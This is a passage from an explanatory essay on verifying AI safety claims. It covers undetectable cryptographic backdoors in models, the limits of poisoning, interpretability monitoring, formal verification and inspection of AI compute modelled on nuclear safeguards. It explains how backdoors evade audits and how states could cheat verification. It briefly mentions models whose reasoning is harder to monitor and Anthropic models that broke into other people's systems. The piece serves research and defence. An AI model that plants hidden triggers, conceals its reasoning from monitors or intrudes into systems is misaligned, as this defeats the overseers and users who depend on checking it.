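A customer who pays the company learns which digits to change. The bank can test the model as much as it likes, but the backdoored model differs from one without the backdoor only on applications with a valid signature. Finding such an application would require forging a signature, which is infeasible under the cryptographic assumption. Seeing a few applications that triggered the backdoor doesn't help the bank make new ones either.

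This first construction works on any model, but its guarantee covers only people who send inputs and read answers. Somebody who inspects the model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two other constructions that stay hidden even if the bank has the weights and the training data. In these, the dishonest company runs the training method the bank asked for, on the right data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. It draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern, but they look random to anyone without the key.

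For one type of model, telling these numbers from honestly generated random ones would require solving *continuous learning with errors*. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve efficiently, which involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other type, a neural network with one hidden layer, the assumption is about the difficulty of problems like finding a hidden group of people who all know each other in a huge random network of acquaintances.

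Both types are far simpler than a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This is true of backdoors built their way. An auditor may still find a backdoor left by a careless attacker, but a verifier can't confirm that there is no backdoor without ruling out a careful attacker too.

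The guarantee would weaken if somebody learned to solve the underlying problems. In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken widely used encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then published four papers. One describes a quantum computing attack, found by an internal Claude model, on two lattice-based encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of such systems. None of the papers gives auditors a practical way to find the lattice-based backdoor. A result that did might be bad news overall, since the same family of problems protects encrypted messages.

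Not every attacker can plant such a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of examples can learn any rule that the model can. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with a learnable secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

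This is reassuring about outsiders who slip poisoned examples into a company's training data. It is less reassuring to someone who doubts the company itself, because a developer also controls the random numbers and can edit the weights directly. Kaneko excludes those methods, so the 2022 result still holds. The proof also assumes the defender has a sample of inputs already labeled as triggers or harmless, which an auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger exists doesn't have.

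Preventing a backdoor or making it harmless may work better than looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to do this. They show that the signature backdoor can survive a little more training by the customer. Adding random noise to every input may destroy the trigger if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger needs, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

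The most promising way is to check the training instead of the model. The verifier supplies the random numbers, and the company proves that it used them in the agreed procedure. This replaces the claim "there is no hidden trigger" with "we trained the model like this", which has a definite record behind it. But the proof takes much more work than the training, and the parties must agree on the procedure beforehand. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the problem open for cases where customers hire a company for its expertise in designing the training, as they do with every leading model.

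### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *interpretability* study the numbers inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers, and can sometimes see things that the answers don't reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical test of six models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

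Developers increasingly need such tools because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate what its models were "thinking" when they broke into other people's systems.

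For years, researchers hoped to understand a whole model, which might have let them confirm that it contained nothing dangerous. The two best-known teams have moved away from this goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

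Inspection is therefore much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. As with an audit, the value of a clean result depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for hidden triggers. Researchers can estimate it by planting triggers and counting how many the tool finds, but a determined developer may hide a trigger better than they did. For the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the weights, no efficient tool can detect them noticeably better than chance, so a clean result should not change anyone's belief about whether one is present.

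### A proof covers a model of the world

Because a proof can cover every case, some researchers hope to prove that an AI system will never cause certain kinds of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes this approach, which requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

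*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) mainly challenges that last condition. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the software would not make it fail. They had no guarantee that the lander would land, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

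The gap is wider for the harms that people fear most. Dickson argues that proving a newly designed virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had made a related argument about computer models in the earth sciences. They held that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because such a system is never closed and something outside the model can always affect it. Repeated correct predictions give a model only partial support.

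Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a more ambitious claim than the one they make. One commenter points out that the proposals include narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating a human body. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, adds that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify existing software. They can use these systems, he says, to protect the computers and cryptographic keys that a hostile AI would attack.

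Another commenter, who favours software that comes with proofs, accepts this for a program's own behaviour. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But they can't prove that it never sends a series of harmless-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database, because nobody has a description of every way in which a program could damage anything else.

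Distinguishing negative claims about a program from negative claims about the world seems to describe the dispute better than asking whether proofs "work". A proof could show that, for every possible request, no answer reaches a user without passing the program's filter. Attestation could then show that the service was running that program, which would be better evidence than checking the filter's records on ten days. But a proof about the program can't establish that no answer ever helps anybody commit a cyberattack, because that is a claim about the world.

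In 2024 Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. They were right, and writing proofs is now much less of an obstacle, but someone still has to write the specification and the model of the world. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an advocate of the approach describes how researchers used software to extract an algorithm from a trained model, then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. This worked because addition has an exact mathematical definition. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of AI writing verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

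### Declared and undeclared computing

For the claim that nobody is training a secret model, the model's behaviour is no help, because the verifier doesn't have the model. The evidence has to come from the computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, ask how rival states could check each other's large-scale AI work, which they define as using thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Each state, or each company in it, would first declare what chips it has and what it uses them for. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

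1. The declared work really took place as declared. For example, this training run produced this model.
2. The declared models and data follow the rules. The model may have to pass a safety test, for instance.
3. The known data centres did no large-scale work that is missing from the declarations.
4. There are no secret data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could do such work.

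If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation has occurred. The verifier can examine the subjects of the first two, although the owner will want to keep the weights and data confidential. The last two claim that something is absent, and checking that a log has no missing entries poses the same problem.

The third can be checked by accounting for chip use. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If the declared work adds up to 6 million and power meters show that the chips were idle for the other 3 million, little capacity remains for secret work. But the meters have to be accurate. An error of 5% of capacity would leave 450,000 chip-days unexplained, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period, which counts as large-scale. In a data centre a tenth of the size, the same percentage error would hide only 500 chips.

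Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because other traces are less useful. Electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up almost no space. Looking only at public products would miss a model that a state used in secret.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation at the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a sensible cheat will build a secret data centre. The whole system then has about a 30% chance of catching the cheat, and improving the other three checks won't raise that chance.

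### Six layers and what is missing from them

Baker and colleagues propose to make up for weak checks with six largely independent *layers*. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could do all four checks by itself if it worked fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips run only approved system software and log what they do. | Engineers have to secure the chips against their own owners and against untrustworthy suppliers, and may have to replace existing ones. |
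| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declarations. | Nobody can yet reliably tell from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work. | A cheat may design code and data to fool the repeat, and the expected power use is hard to predict. |
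| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so. | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Some people lie well. |
| Intelligence agencies | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking. | Other countries can't easily check the findings. |

Three independent layers of verification that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Layers that share a weakness add less. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews may both miss a violation that only twenty loyal engineers know about.

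The three layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation, but the other three need a great deal of engineering. Somebody has to develop a way to confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design, build tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and set up small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on such problems. They found plausible approaches to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet.

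Verification also gets harder over time. Chips get faster and training methods more efficient, so a cheat needs fewer chips every year to reach a given ability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent a particular ability forever. Verifiers could still monitor the most advanced work and give others time to prepare defences.

Most of this wouldn't establish whether anyone has an unguarded copy of the model in the 99% claim. Running one copy for a few customers takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and such small uses can fall within the sensors' margin of error. Chip features and network taps might detect them if every chip were covered.

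### What nuclear inspectors do about secrecy

Baker and colleagues started from a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and compare the results with the state's accounts. They check the declaration for *correctness*, meaning that the declared material is there, and for *completeness*, meaning that the state has left nothing out.

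A state's declaration of its nuclear material can be accurate but leave out a great deal. Until 1991 the IAEA inspected mainly declared material in Iraq. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency then strengthened its methods. Since 1997 states have been able to accept an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that shouldn't be there.

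AI would be harder to inspect in several ways. Nuclear material lasts, so an inspector who doubts last year's figure can weigh the material again. If nobody recorded how a chip was used, an inspector cannot measure that use later. Training a forbidden model also leaves no residue on the chip. A state can copy a finished model in minutes, whereas producing enough plutonium for a bomb takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant. But the most advanced AI work still needs enormous buildings full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide completely.

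The IAEA's published conclusions reflect how much it could check. For a state without an Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It drops the word "declared" only if the state has a protocol in force and a broad evaluation has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. The agency doesn't assume that a state refusing access is compliant, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.
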